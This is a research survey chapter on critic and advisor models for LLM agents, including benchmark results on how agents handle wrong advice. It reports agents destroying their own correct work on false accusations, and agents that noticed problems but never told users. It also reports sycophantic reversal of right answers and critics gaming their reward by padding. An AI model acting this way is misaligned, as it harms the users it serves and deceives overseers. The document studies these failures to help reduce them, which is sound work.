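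In the documentation's example, a user wants a Go program that shares jobs among several workers and shuts down cleanly. The advisor points out that the tricky part is finishing the jobs already in progress. It recommends first closing the channel that brings in new jobs and then waiting for the workers, and the actor writes the program.

Sending the full transcript prevents the actor from leaving out evidence against its own plan, as it might in a summary. The actor can still include a specific question by writing it just before the call. But an advisor without tools can't open files or run tests that the actor missed. OpenAI's later code reviewer improved when it gained these abilities.

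Anthropic also requires the advisor to be at least as capable as the actor, so two equally capable models can advise each other. Small critics helped stronger actors in several experiments described earlier, but those critics were trained on the task. Anthropic's advisors are general-purpose models without that training.

### Gains and costs

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), which announced the tool, gives results for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where agents fix real bugs in nine programming languages, the advisor raised Sonnet's score by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%. The scores are averages over five trials of 300 problems each, so Sonnet solved about eight more problems per trial with the advisor.

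The two runs differed in more than the advisor. Sonnet without the advisor had thinking turned on, so it could write out its reasoning before acting. Sonnet with the advisor had thinking turned off and was given special instructions for coding. Since users pay for thinking tokens, some of the saving may come from turning thinking off. The effect on the score is harder to guess, because the lack of thinking probably lowered it while the coding instructions may have raised it.

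Thinking can't explain all of the savings, though. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Sonnet scored higher and cost less per task with the advisor, even though none of the runs used thinking and the advised runs had no special coding instructions.

Asking a more expensive model for advice can lower the total cost of a task if the advice saves enough steps, because the actor rereads the growing conversation at every step. If the advisor costs $r$ times as much per token as the actor, it has to save about $r$ steps to cover the cost of reading the transcript once, and more if the actor gets a discount for text it has read before.

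The largest reported gain was on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Haiku answered 19.7% correctly on its own and 41.2% with the advisor. This comparison is cleaner because neither run used thinking or the coding instructions. The difference, about 270 questions, is far too large to be chance. The advisor made Haiku more expensive to run, but the pair still cost 85% less per task than Sonnet alone, though it scored 29% lower.

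The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports results for newer models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score at 63% of the cost, consulting it roughly once per task. These figures help someone choose between this pairing and Fable 5 alone, but they don't measure the value of the advice, because Sonnet 5 would reach some share of Fable 5's score without it.

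Anthropic also suggests the reverse arrangement, in which Fable 5 plans the work and delegates it to several copies of Sonnet 5. According to The Decoder, this achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. The stronger model is then a manager rather than a critic, and the weaker ones don't decide when to involve it.

Anthropic notes in its documentation that the advisor helps less as the actor gets closer to it in ability. This makes sense for an advisor with no special training or extra information, because when the two models are equally capable, the arrangement is close to self-critique.

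### When the actor should ask

The advisor sees only what the actor has already found, so it has little to base advice on if the actor asks too early. If the actor asks too late, it has already committed to an approach. For coding, Anthropic recommends a first consultation after the actor has read a few files but before it edits any. On difficult tasks, it recommends another once the new code and test results are in the transcript. The suggested instructions tell the actor to save its work before this last consultation in case the session ends while it is waiting. These instructions usually lead to two or three consultations per task.

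Without such instructions, actors tend to ask too rarely on coding tasks. This agrees with what Asawa and colleagues found when they let frontier models decide for themselves. Anthropic tested two remedies. The first was a reminder before the actor's second turn if it had not yet consulted the advisor. The second was stricter instructions, including a rule to consult the advisor before making the first change to a file or anything else.

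| Remedy | Actor or tasks | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Haiku 4.5 | About +7 |
| Reminder | Sonnet | Not measurable |
| Reminder | Opus | Slightly negative |
| Reminder | Tasks where the first consultation normally came at turn 7 or later | −3 to −4 |
| Stricter instructions | Haiku 4.5, coding | About +7.5 |
| Stricter instructions | Haiku 4.5, web browsing | About −4 |
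| Stricter instructions | Opus, tasks where it had asked too rarely | +7 to +10 |
| Stricter instructions | Opus, mixed tasks | Roughly zero |

These are internal tests, and Anthropic doesn't give the size of most of them. They also used models that Anthropic has since replaced, so the exact figures may not apply to Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.5.

The losses may have come from asking for advice too early. After the reminder, Haiku 4.5 consulted the advisor immediately in 98% of attempts and Sonnet did in 74%. On a task where the actor would normally have spent six turns gathering information, the advisor had almost nothing to read, and the early consultation could replace a better-timed one. The reminder did no harm in browsing runs, where the actor already consulted the advisor 86% of the time. Anthropic therefore advises developers to measure when their actor normally first asks for advice and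 to send any reminder later than that.

Developers have limited control over when a model asks for advice. They can force a consultation with older models, but the newest ones, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject such requests. Claude Code has no setting to force or limit consultations, so users can only ask for more or fewer in their instructions.

### A small critic before important actions

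An actor can't ask for advice about a mistake it hasn't noticed, so Jiang and colleagues required a critic to review the actions where a mistake would matter most. Their actor, Claude-4 Sonnet, handled customer-service requests in τ-bench and planned trips in UserBench. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, reviewed each proposed action that would change the company's records, such as canceling a flight, and each final travel recommendation. The actor then used the critique to revise its proposal, and only the revised action took effect.

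The critic checked whether the actor was breaking a rule, for example by allowing a return that company policy forbids, or inventing one and refusing a valid request. However, a refusal changes nothing in the company's records, so on τ-bench this trigger would seem to miss many mistaken refusals.

The table shows the same actor's average results with different critics. The τ-bench figures are percentages of tasks completed, and the UserBench figures are scores out of 100 that give partial credit for suitable but unnecessarily expensive choices.

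| Critic | τ-bench | UserBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 32.8 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 61.0 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 65.5 | 41.8 |

All three untrained Qwen critics did better on average than Claude. Jiang and colleagues argue that checking work takes less ability than producing it. This explains why a small critic might be enough, but not why Claude did worse than a 4-billion-parameter model. Claude was reviewing its own work, and models often miss their own errors. Testing a large critic from another family could have shown whether this was the reason.

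The τ-bench differences are also small. Over five runs of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, replacing Claude with Qwen3-8B as the critic gained fewer than two airline tasks and about one retail task per run. The UserBench gap is more convincing because it is larger and comes from 255 tasks.

To fine-tune the critic, the researchers had the actor attempt each training task five times and kept the tasks it failed at least twice. They ran those tasks with the critic and kept the runs that succeeded after the critic objected to something. The critic learned from its own comments in these runs, so the method needs no stronger model to write examples. However, some of those comments may not have contributed to the success.

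### A critic that warns of pitfalls

A developer may not know in advance which steps are risky. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to identify them. The critic is a world model, meaning that it predicts how the environment will respond to an action.

The first experiments used critics that commented on every step, and varied how far ahead the critics looked. The actor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the critics were versions of Qwen3.5-27B. The actor was tested on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and the table gives the percentage it completed.

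| What the critic predicts | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 54.6 | 72.7 |
| The immediate result of the action | 58.5 | 73.1 |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 66.7 | 74.1 |
| Everything up to the end of the task | 65.6 | 71.1 |

Looking ahead to the next subgoal worked best, but the actor changed its action at fewer than a fifth of the steps. The researchers sampled 400 predictions that had changed an action and 400 that had not. Another model judged that 76.8% of those that had changed an action warned of a failure or a lack of progress, compared with 29.0% of the others.

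They then passed on only the warnings. A critic that comments on every step makes the actor choose twice each time, so a task with $N$ steps needs $2N$ calls to the actor. If the critic comments on only a share $q$ of steps, the number falls to

$$N(1+q)$$

On ScienceWorld, the critic gave warnings at 44.4% of steps, which should cut calls by 28%. The average number of calls fell by 27%, from 36.5 to 26.7, and the success rate was still 65.2%. On WebArena-Lite, the success rate was 72.9%, barely above the 72.7% without a critic. The evidence for passing on only warnings therefore comes mainly from ScienceWorld.

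The final system, the Pitfall Anticipation World Model (PAWM), reads every action the actor model proposes and either lets it pass or describes the likely failure and how to avoid it. To create the training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared successful and failed runs of the same task, found the step where the failed run went wrong, and wrote a warning based only on what the actor could have known at that step. PAWM was fine-tuned on these warnings and then trained further with GRPO, using the actor's success on the whole task as the reward.

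Fine-tuning, the first stage, raised the actor's success rate to 71.4% on ScienceWorld and 75.0% on WebArena-Lite. GRPO, the second stage, raised it to 78.9% and 80.4%. The share of ScienceWorld tasks that the actor solved at least once in three runs rose only from 84.5% to 87.5% during GRPO. Wang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning supplied most of the knowledge and GRPO made the actor use it more reliably.

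Good timing was probably not the main reason for the first-stage gains, since showing the actor a successful run of a similar task raised its success rate on ScienceWorld to 70.2%, only 1.2 points below PAWM before GRPO. Knowledge of the environment helped whether it came from an example run or from PAWM. PAWM still led on ScienceWorld after the other trained critics also received GRPO training. On WebArena-Lite, only PAWM received it, so its lead there is harder to interpret.

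The critic also had to learn how often to warn. Most steps in the training data had no warning, so a critic trained on the unadjusted data warned at only 3.2% of steps on ScienceWorld, but it still raised the success rate from 54.6% to 67.2%. Versions trained on more balanced data did better. The success rate reached 72.3% with warnings at 26.4% of steps, then fell to 69.9% with warnings at 47.0% of steps. A few well-timed warnings therefore brought most of the benefit. On WebArena-Lite, a critic that warned at 14.6% of steps lowered the success rate to 69.9%, while one that warned at 31.0% raised it to 75.0%.

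PAWM also helped actors it had not trained with, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and the open models GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. As with Asawa and colleagues' advisors, this is probably because it supplies facts. But those facts apply to only one environment, so a developer working in another has to collect new runs and retrain the critic.

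## What the advised model does with wrong advice

An actor can follow bad advice or ignore good advice. CriticGPT's critique of the `/safedir` function identified two real vulnerabilities but also exaggerated the danger of opening the file in read-only mode. An actor that accepted the whole critique would have changed a line that was fine, while rejecting it would have left the directory exposed.

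Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose an actor follows a share $a$ of the critiques it receives and can't tell the good ones from the bad. If it followed all of them, it would correct a share $s$ of its wrong answers and spoil a share $f$ of its right ones. Its correction rate is then $as$ and its damage rate $af$, so the earlier formula for the change in accuracy becomes

$$p_1 - p_0 = a\big[(1-p_0)s - p_0 f\big]$$

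If an actor starts with half its answers right, with $s = 0.4$ and $f = 0.2$, following every critique corrects 20 answers out of 100 and spoils 10. Following only half of the critiques halves both numbers, to 10 corrected and five spoiled. To do better, the actor has to follow good advice more often than bad.

### Giving way too easily

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle bad advice by adding a misleading suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, a model that could see the correct solution wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as a diagnosis that pointed to the wrong file. The suggestions were written in the user's voice and began with words like "I think", so the agent could ignore them and the original solution still worked.

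Scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows scores on three of the benchmarks, which cover command-line work, software bugs and customer service, before and after the researchers added the suggestion.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.4 → 36.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 | 88.8 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.5 → 44.9 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 85.6 → 53.8 |
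| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.4 → 53.9 | 79.8 → 71.4 | 91.4 → 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 89.2 → 79.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 89.1 → 68.8 |

The largest relative loss was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench. Comparisons between companies' models are less reliable on that benchmark because each Gemini model got suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT got suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model may be more likely to follow wrong suggestions that it wrote itself.

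Agents that can test their work are partly protected from wrong advice. When Wu and colleagues ordered agents to always follow the misleading suggestion on SWE-bench Verified, the agents still solved between 50.2% and 60.6% of the tasks, because running the tests let them correct course. In customer service, the agents recognized the problem in their private reasoning in 92.1% of runs on average, but in 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, they never told the user.

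An agent that notices a false claim and acts on it anyway can do damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in which an agent's work is already correct when a message or file blames it for a later problem. The agent can't access the evidence that would settle the matter, which might be on another company's dashboard, for example. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

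Across 14 models running in Claude Code, agents damaged their own correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it. Claude Opus 5 damaged its work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had already cited the evidence supporting that work. The small Qwen-3.5-9B nearly always accepted the blame before doing damage.

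*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) used a simpler test with six older models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. A scripted user then contradicted the model without giving a reason and asked it to reconsider. The models abandoned a right answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%.

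With only two possible answers, a user who always contradicts the model is right whenever the model is wrong, so what Jittham calls "false pressure" favored the right answer in about 40% of trials. Even a model that changed its answers at random when contradicted would lose more right answers than it gained, because it started with more right answers than wrong ones. The models seem to have done worse than that. Dividing by the size of each starting group gives a damage rate of about 32% for initially right answers and a correction rate of about 15% for initially wrong ones.

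However, the figures are not fully consistent. Losing 19.4% and gaining 6.1% should lower accuracy by 13.3 points, but the paper reports a fall of 6.3 points from a separate baseline. Accuracy fell for all six models, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

### From users to critics

None of these experiments used a critic model, so applying their results to critics is an inference. The bad advice in XYEval and Jittham's test came from a user, while CAVE-Bench used sources such as colleagues' messages, project files and misleading records of the agent's own past work. Developers train models to satisfy users, so a model might accept a user's bad advice but judge another model's advice on its merits.

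In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, added a statement in favor of a wrong option, and varied its source. Experts, reference works and other apparently credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user's opinion did. Results from a lookup tool were particularly persuasive. A source also had more influence when the prompt gave it a better track record.

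The models gave in to wrong advice about as often when the prompt said that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. So they didn't seem to be trying to please whoever would read it, either.

Critics are often presented as credible in similar ways. Anthropic's advisor tool delivers advice as a tool result, and the suggested instructions describe the advisor as a "stronger reviewer model". If the pattern holds, actors will probably defer to such a critic at least as much as to a user. But Shapira and colleagues did not test a critic that reads the actor's work and explains what is wrong with it.

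In a debate, the wrong reasoning comes from other models. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with some groups including the same model more than once. Each model answered a question, read the others' answers and reasoning, and updated its own answer, for two rounds. Debate was less accurate than a majority vote on the first answers in 21 of 30 combinations of group and benchmark. The accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

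Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the other models agreed with it. Promising a payoff for correct answers did not help. The models were small and read each other's answers rather than critiques. On grade-school arithmetic, debate helped in six of the ten groups, perhaps because a model can check a worked calculation more easily than an appeal to common sense.

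The most direct evidence comes from critics described earlier, such as the untrained advisor that lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax test and the fine-tuned critic that led Qwen2.5-Coder to break more of its working programs. But we can't tell from these results how much of the harm came from deferring to false claims, because an actor can also break a program while following harmless advice. A cleaner experiment would give an actor the same false claim from a user and from a critic.

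### Good advice that goes unused

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the opposite error, failing to use good advice. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick had up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. The researchers removed the final answer from the feedback. On competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the good feedback.

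Most of the remaining errors occurred because models failed to use clear, accurate feedback; a minority came from bad feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options. In some cases, a model may have accepted the advice but been unable to carry it out, as happened when Kim and colleagues' actor received the more ambitious critique of its martial-arts story.

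Agents may also do worse when they don't use the advice they get. In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash fixed 18% of a set of software bugs alone and 48% with advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 62% when it did the work itself. *Ask Your Advisor* treats choosing when to ask and using the advice as separate problems. Asking at the wrong time or failing to use the advice could explain part of the gap between 48% and 62%, as could Flash's own mistakes.

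Shapira and colleagues also measured the trade-off between the two errors. In half of their questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, and in the other half the reverse was true. The table shows the percentage of suggestions each model adopted.

| Model | Suggested by the user | Suggested by a trustworthy source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 98 |

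Measuring only resistance to users makes Opus look much safer than Sonnet, but misses the correct advice it rejected. If Opus adopted just 27% of the trustworthy source's suggestions, it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Sonnet must have accepted at least 96% of the source's wrong suggestions. Instructions that warned models about deferring to users also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

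Deferring to users and accepting correct advice seem to depend partly on the same weights. In two small open models, setting to zero 1,000 weights (out of billions) that supported deference to users reduced that deference, but the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources. Their general abilities barely changed.

This trade-off makes it hard to interpret fixes that researchers have tested only on bad advice. Wu and colleagues found that a general warning about misleading suggestions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on Terminal-Bench from 46.7% to 18.3% but did not reduce its loss on SWE-bench Verified. Naming the exact suggestion to distrust nearly eliminated both losses, but a developer who knew which advice was bad could delete it.

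Mao and colleagues told agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing any verified work. Across two models, each in four agent programs, this lowered the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%. When they blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action, the share fell to 11.9%. However, every suggestion in XYEval is misleading and every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would do well on both benchmarks. Mao and colleagues leave justified accusations to future work.

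A more specific critique might reduce both errors. In an example from *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 Nano had the right strategy for a counting problem but counted one case twice. One critique correctly marked the answer wrong but recommended a different approach, so the model abandoned its strategy and made a new error. Another marked the first four steps correct and specified that the fifth needed to subtract one, and the model fixed only that step. This is a single example, but it shows how a critique can identify what to keep as well as what to change.

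### Training an actor to weigh criticism

*ReCrit* trains the actor itself, with a separate reward for each combination of right or wrong answers before and after criticism. Suppose four attempts at one question each produce a different combination. The table compares a plain reward for a right final answer with invented weights for the four combinations. The advantages follow GRPO's formula.

| Outcome | Plain reward | Advantage | Invented weight | Advantage |
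|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 1 | +1 | +2 | +1.18 |
| Stayed right | 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.51 |
| Stayed wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Damaged | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1.52 |

The plain reward gives no extra credit for corrections, and it scores giving up a right answer no lower than failing a question that was too hard from the start. The unequal weights give each of the four outcomes a different reward.

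They also determine how doubtful the actor should be before it changes its answer. On a yes-or-no question, let $q$ be the probability that the first answer is right. With the invented weights, keeping the answer earns $q$ on average, and switching earns $2(1-q) - 2q$. Switching pays when

$$2 - 4q > q, \quad \text{or} \quad q < 0.4$$

With the plain reward, the actor gains on average by changing its answer whenever $q$ is below 0.5. *ReCrit*'s default weights are 1 for a correction, 0.6 for staying right, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for damage, which lower the threshold to about 0.41. A developer can make the actor more cautious by raising the penalty for damage. But the weights matter only when a group contains both right and wrong first answers. Otherwise they cancel out, as they would for a critic trained with GRPO.

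*ReCrit*'s results suggest that training can improve an actor's judgment as well as its caution. The next table gives the percentage of all questions on which Qwen3.5-9B changed a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over three science benchmarks. Each row except the plain reward adds something to the row above.

| Training | Corrected | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 |
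| Plain reward for a right final answer | 3.89 | 3.72 |
| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.54 | 3.33 |
| Adjusted weights | 7.27 | 2.17 |
| More weight on the response to criticism | 8.11 | 1.68 |
| A separate model that settles the final answer | 13.54 | 4.58 |

The plain reward increased corrections and damage by about the same amount. The four-outcome reward and the two adjustments after it nearly tripled corrections while reducing damage by more than a third. Making the actor more or less responsive could not do both on its own. The last step added many more corrections but also raised damage above the untrained model's level. Overall accuracy still rose from 45.4% to 55.6%. The version without the last step might be better for tasks where mistakes are hard to undo.

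The penalty for staying wrong also needs careful tuning. Raising it from zero to 0.1 increased corrections, but at 0.4 the actor corrected fewer wrong answers and changed more correct answers to wrong ones.

The criticism in the *ReCrit* experiments came from fixed templates that opposed, questioned or supported the answer at random and contained no scientific content. The actor therefore learned to recheck its work without relying on the critic's tone. *ReCrit* does not show whether the actor would get better at judging a detailed argument that contains a mistake.

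### Telling the actor how to treat advice

Developers who can't train the actor have to rely on instructions, which vary in how much freedom they allow. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) lets the actor depart from the advice when the evidence conflicts with it. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) requires the actor to run the critic's corrected step as its next action. This stricter rule is easier to justify because the critic first investigates the problem with tools in a copy of the environment, so it may have information the actor lacks.

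The advisor in Anthropic's tool is a more capable model than the actor but has no tools of its own. The suggested instructions for coding tasks tell the actor to give the advice "serious weight", but to adapt if a recommended step fails or a primary source contradicts a specific claim, for instance when a file doesn't contain what the advisor said it did.

The instructions also tell the actor not to treat its own passing test as evidence against the advice, because the test may check something else. This is often true. For example, a test that requests a file in `/safedir-old` can pass while a symbolic link still leads out of `/safedir`. But the rule is too broad. If the advisor claims that symbolic links get through, and a test follows one and gets an error, the test is good evidence that the advisor invented the bug.

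If the actor has already found evidence that contradicts the advice, it is instructed not to switch silently but to call the advisor once more, describe the conflict and ask what would settle it. This should help when the advisor overlooked something in a long transcript, and it makes the actor state its evidence before abandoning it. But the second opinion comes from the same model, which still can't open files or run tests, and may repeat its mistake. The actor is also instructed to raise the conflict with the advisor rather than the user.

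Anthropic's rules have the actor give the advice serious weight unless it finds evidence against it, while Mao and colleagues' rule has the agent keep its verified work unless it finds evidence for a change. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as in CAVE-Bench. Leaning toward the advice makes sense for a draft that the actor can easily restore, especially if the advisor is much more capable. It is safer for the actor to leave things as they are and ask before it deletes a certificate or cancels a flight.

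Anthropic has published results on when actors call the advisor and how long its advice should be, but none that isolate the rules for weighing advice. The stricter instructions that raised Haiku 4.5's coding scores included those rules, but they also required the model to ask for advice before its first change, so the gain could have come from either. Testing the rules would require giving actors advice already known to be right or wrong, with and without the rules, and counting how often they follow wrong advice and reject right advice. It would also help to know how often actors make the extra call when they find a conflict, and how often they reach the right decision.

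## How critics and the models they advise overfit

A model overfits when it learns to score well in one setup instead of getting better at the task. A critic's setup includes something that scores the result, usually includes an actor, and sometimes includes the right answer, so the critic can overfit in several ways. The five failures in the table can occur together, but they need different tests.

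| Failure | Optimization target | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic exploits its reward | A score for the critique | The critic finds text that scores well but isn't good criticism | The reward rises while results on other tests fall |
| The critic fits one actor | One actor's improvement | The advice suits that actor's habits and abilities | The gain shrinks with a different actor |
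| The critic goes stale | The actor's score, while the critic stays the same | The critic keeps addressing mistakes the actor no longer makes | The gain shrinks as the actor's training continues |
| The actor learns to please the judge | The judge's score | The work improves only by the judge's standards | People or another judge see no improvement |
| The critic supplies the answer | The actor's final answer | The actor copies a solution | The gain disappears when the answer is hidden |

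### The critic exploits its reward

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained models to criticize two answers and pick the better one. Rewarding only the pick is risky, because a model can guess the right answer. Even when they picked correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time. The paper therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled human ones.

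The first version measured this resemblance by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to make too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Making more claims can raise recall, and wrong or trivial claims don't lower it. If the human critique has five points, a model that makes four claims and matches three points has a recall of 60%. A model that makes 12 claims and matches four points has a recall of 80%, even if its other eight claims are wrong or trivial.

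The researchers then used F1, which also counts unmatched claims against the critique. Late in training, though, the critiques became very long, the reward for resemblance rose implausibly and the model picked the right answer less often. It had learned to repeat the same criticism. Whether repetition pays under F1 depends on how the scorer counts. Suppose the model makes one of the five human points. Its F1 score is

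$$\frac{2 \times 1}{1+5} = 0.33$$

If the critic makes the same point five times, the score rises to 1 when the scorer counts every copy as a match, but falls to 0.2 when each human point can be matched only once. The researchers told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. *EnGRICH* has its claim extractor keep every repetition as a separate claim, so padding lowers the score as long as each human point counts once.

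Testing the reward on existing critiques would not have revealed the problem. The researchers had labeled 49 critiques by hand and compared several ways of scoring them. The most accurate method, which used recall, agreed with 46 of the labels. But a model had written those critiques before it had any incentive to raise recall, and training then produced a different kind of critique.

Tying the reward to something harder to fake can help. In the final method, a critique earns credit for resembling a human one only if the model also picks the right answer. Most training examples had no human critique, so a second model learned to predict the reward for them. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% on the benchmark RewardBench 2 when the reward for those examples combined this prediction with whether the pick was right, but 35.6% when it used the prediction alone. A 7-billion-parameter model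 from another family scored about the same either way, so a developer can't assume that a reward is safe because one model didn't exploit it.

No actor revised anything in these experiments. If the critic's reward depends on the actor's revised answer, as in CTRL, the critic isn't rewarded for making many complaints unless the answer improves. But that reward makes the critic depend on a particular actor.

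### The critic fits one actor

Some fit between a critic and the actor it advises is useful. Kim and colleagues trained critics with different actors, and the critic trained with Qwen3-8B helped that model more than the others did. This fit becomes a problem when a developer expects the critic to work equally well with a new actor.

*Prompt Codebooks* (Nath, Kumar and Lall, 2026) tests critics from two model families. Its system writes prompts for an actor whose weights never change. The system keeps 16 short instructions, such as one to verify the answer in several steps, and combines four of them into a prompt for each question. During training, a critic compares the actor's answer with the right one and explains which part of the system was at fault. A model then rewrites that part. The critic's own instructions can change in the same way. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average score on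 six benchmarks, which was 35.54 without the system.

| Critic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with updated instructions | 49.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, with updated instructions | 46.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with fixed instructions | 45.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.92 |

The Llama critic beat the Qwen critic by 2.86 points and led on all six benchmarks. This could mean that Llama suits a Llama actor, or just that Llama is the better critic. To tell these apart, we need both actors with both critics. If $S(a,c)$ is the score of actor $a$ with critic $c$, and L and Q stand for Llama and Qwen, the average advantage of a matched critic is

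$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(L,L) - S(L,Q) + S(Q,Q) - S(Q,L)\big]$$

A critic that is simply better helps both actors, so its quality cancels out of the measured advantage of pairing a model with its own critic. Nath and colleagues report three of the four scores needed: 49.44 for Llama with its own critic, 46.58 for Llama with a Qwen critic, and 58.73 for Qwen with its own critic. The advantage is positive unless Qwen would score above 61.59 with a Llama critic. That seems unlikely, since Qwen is the stronger model on these benchmarks, but it would be easy to check.

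A critic can also do much more harm to one actor than to another. Polezhaev and colleagues tested Agent-RRM, a critic trained on another model's critiques and scores, on 20 airline customer-service tasks. It barely changed Qwen3-4B's success rate, which went from 31% to 34%, but cut the larger Qwen3.8-27B's from 74% to 49%. Overfitting may explain the difference, but so could the larger model's higher starting success rate. If the critic turned the same share of each model's successful runs into failures, the larger model's success rate would fall further.

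### The critic goes stale

A critic's advice may stop fitting even the actor it trained with, because the actor's mistakes change as it learns. An agent learning to shop online may not know how to use the website at first. Later it may use the site well but overlook one of the customer's requirements, and advice about how to search won't help with that.

*No More Stale Feedback* tested whether mistakes change in this way. The researchers ran an agent on the same held-out tasks at three phases of its training and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure. The common causes changed from phase to phase, though less clearly in ScienceWorld and in ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, because some errors kept recurring.

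The paper's method, ECHO, trains the actor and the critic together. They start as copies of the same model, and each training step goes as follows:

1. The actor attempts a task, and the environment scores the attempt.
2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The actor attempts the task again under each critique.
4. The environment scores the eight new attempts.
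5. GRPO updates the actor using the new scores, and updates the critic using a reward calculated from them.

If $s_0$ is the score of the first attempt and $s_1$ the score of a new one, both between 0 and 1, the critic's reward is

$$r = \ln\frac{1.1 - s_0}{1.1 - s_1}$$

Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of 0.288, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gives only 0.051. The formula is meant to encourage the small corrections that turn a nearly perfect attempt into a perfect one. However, GRPO only compares critiques of the same attempt, so the starting score $s_0$ cancels out. The formula still gives more weight to differences near the top of the scale. If three new attempts score 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the gap between the lower two scores is four times the gap between the upper two, but the corresponding gap in reward is only 1.6 times as large. Using the plain difference $s_1 - s_0$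 instead lowered the smaller actor's score from 90.0 to 86.7 on WebShop and from 82.9 to 78.6 on ScienceWorld.

To test whether the critic has to keep learning, the researchers repeated the training with the critic frozen. The table compares the results with those from ECHO and from ordinary GRPO, which uses no critic. DeepSearch consists of questions that require repeated searches.

| Actor and training | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch |
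|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no critic | 83.55 | 89.50 | 81.24 | 42.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frozen critic | 84.99 | 92.50 | 72.19 | 42.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 89.97 | 93.75 | 85.63 | 46.75 |

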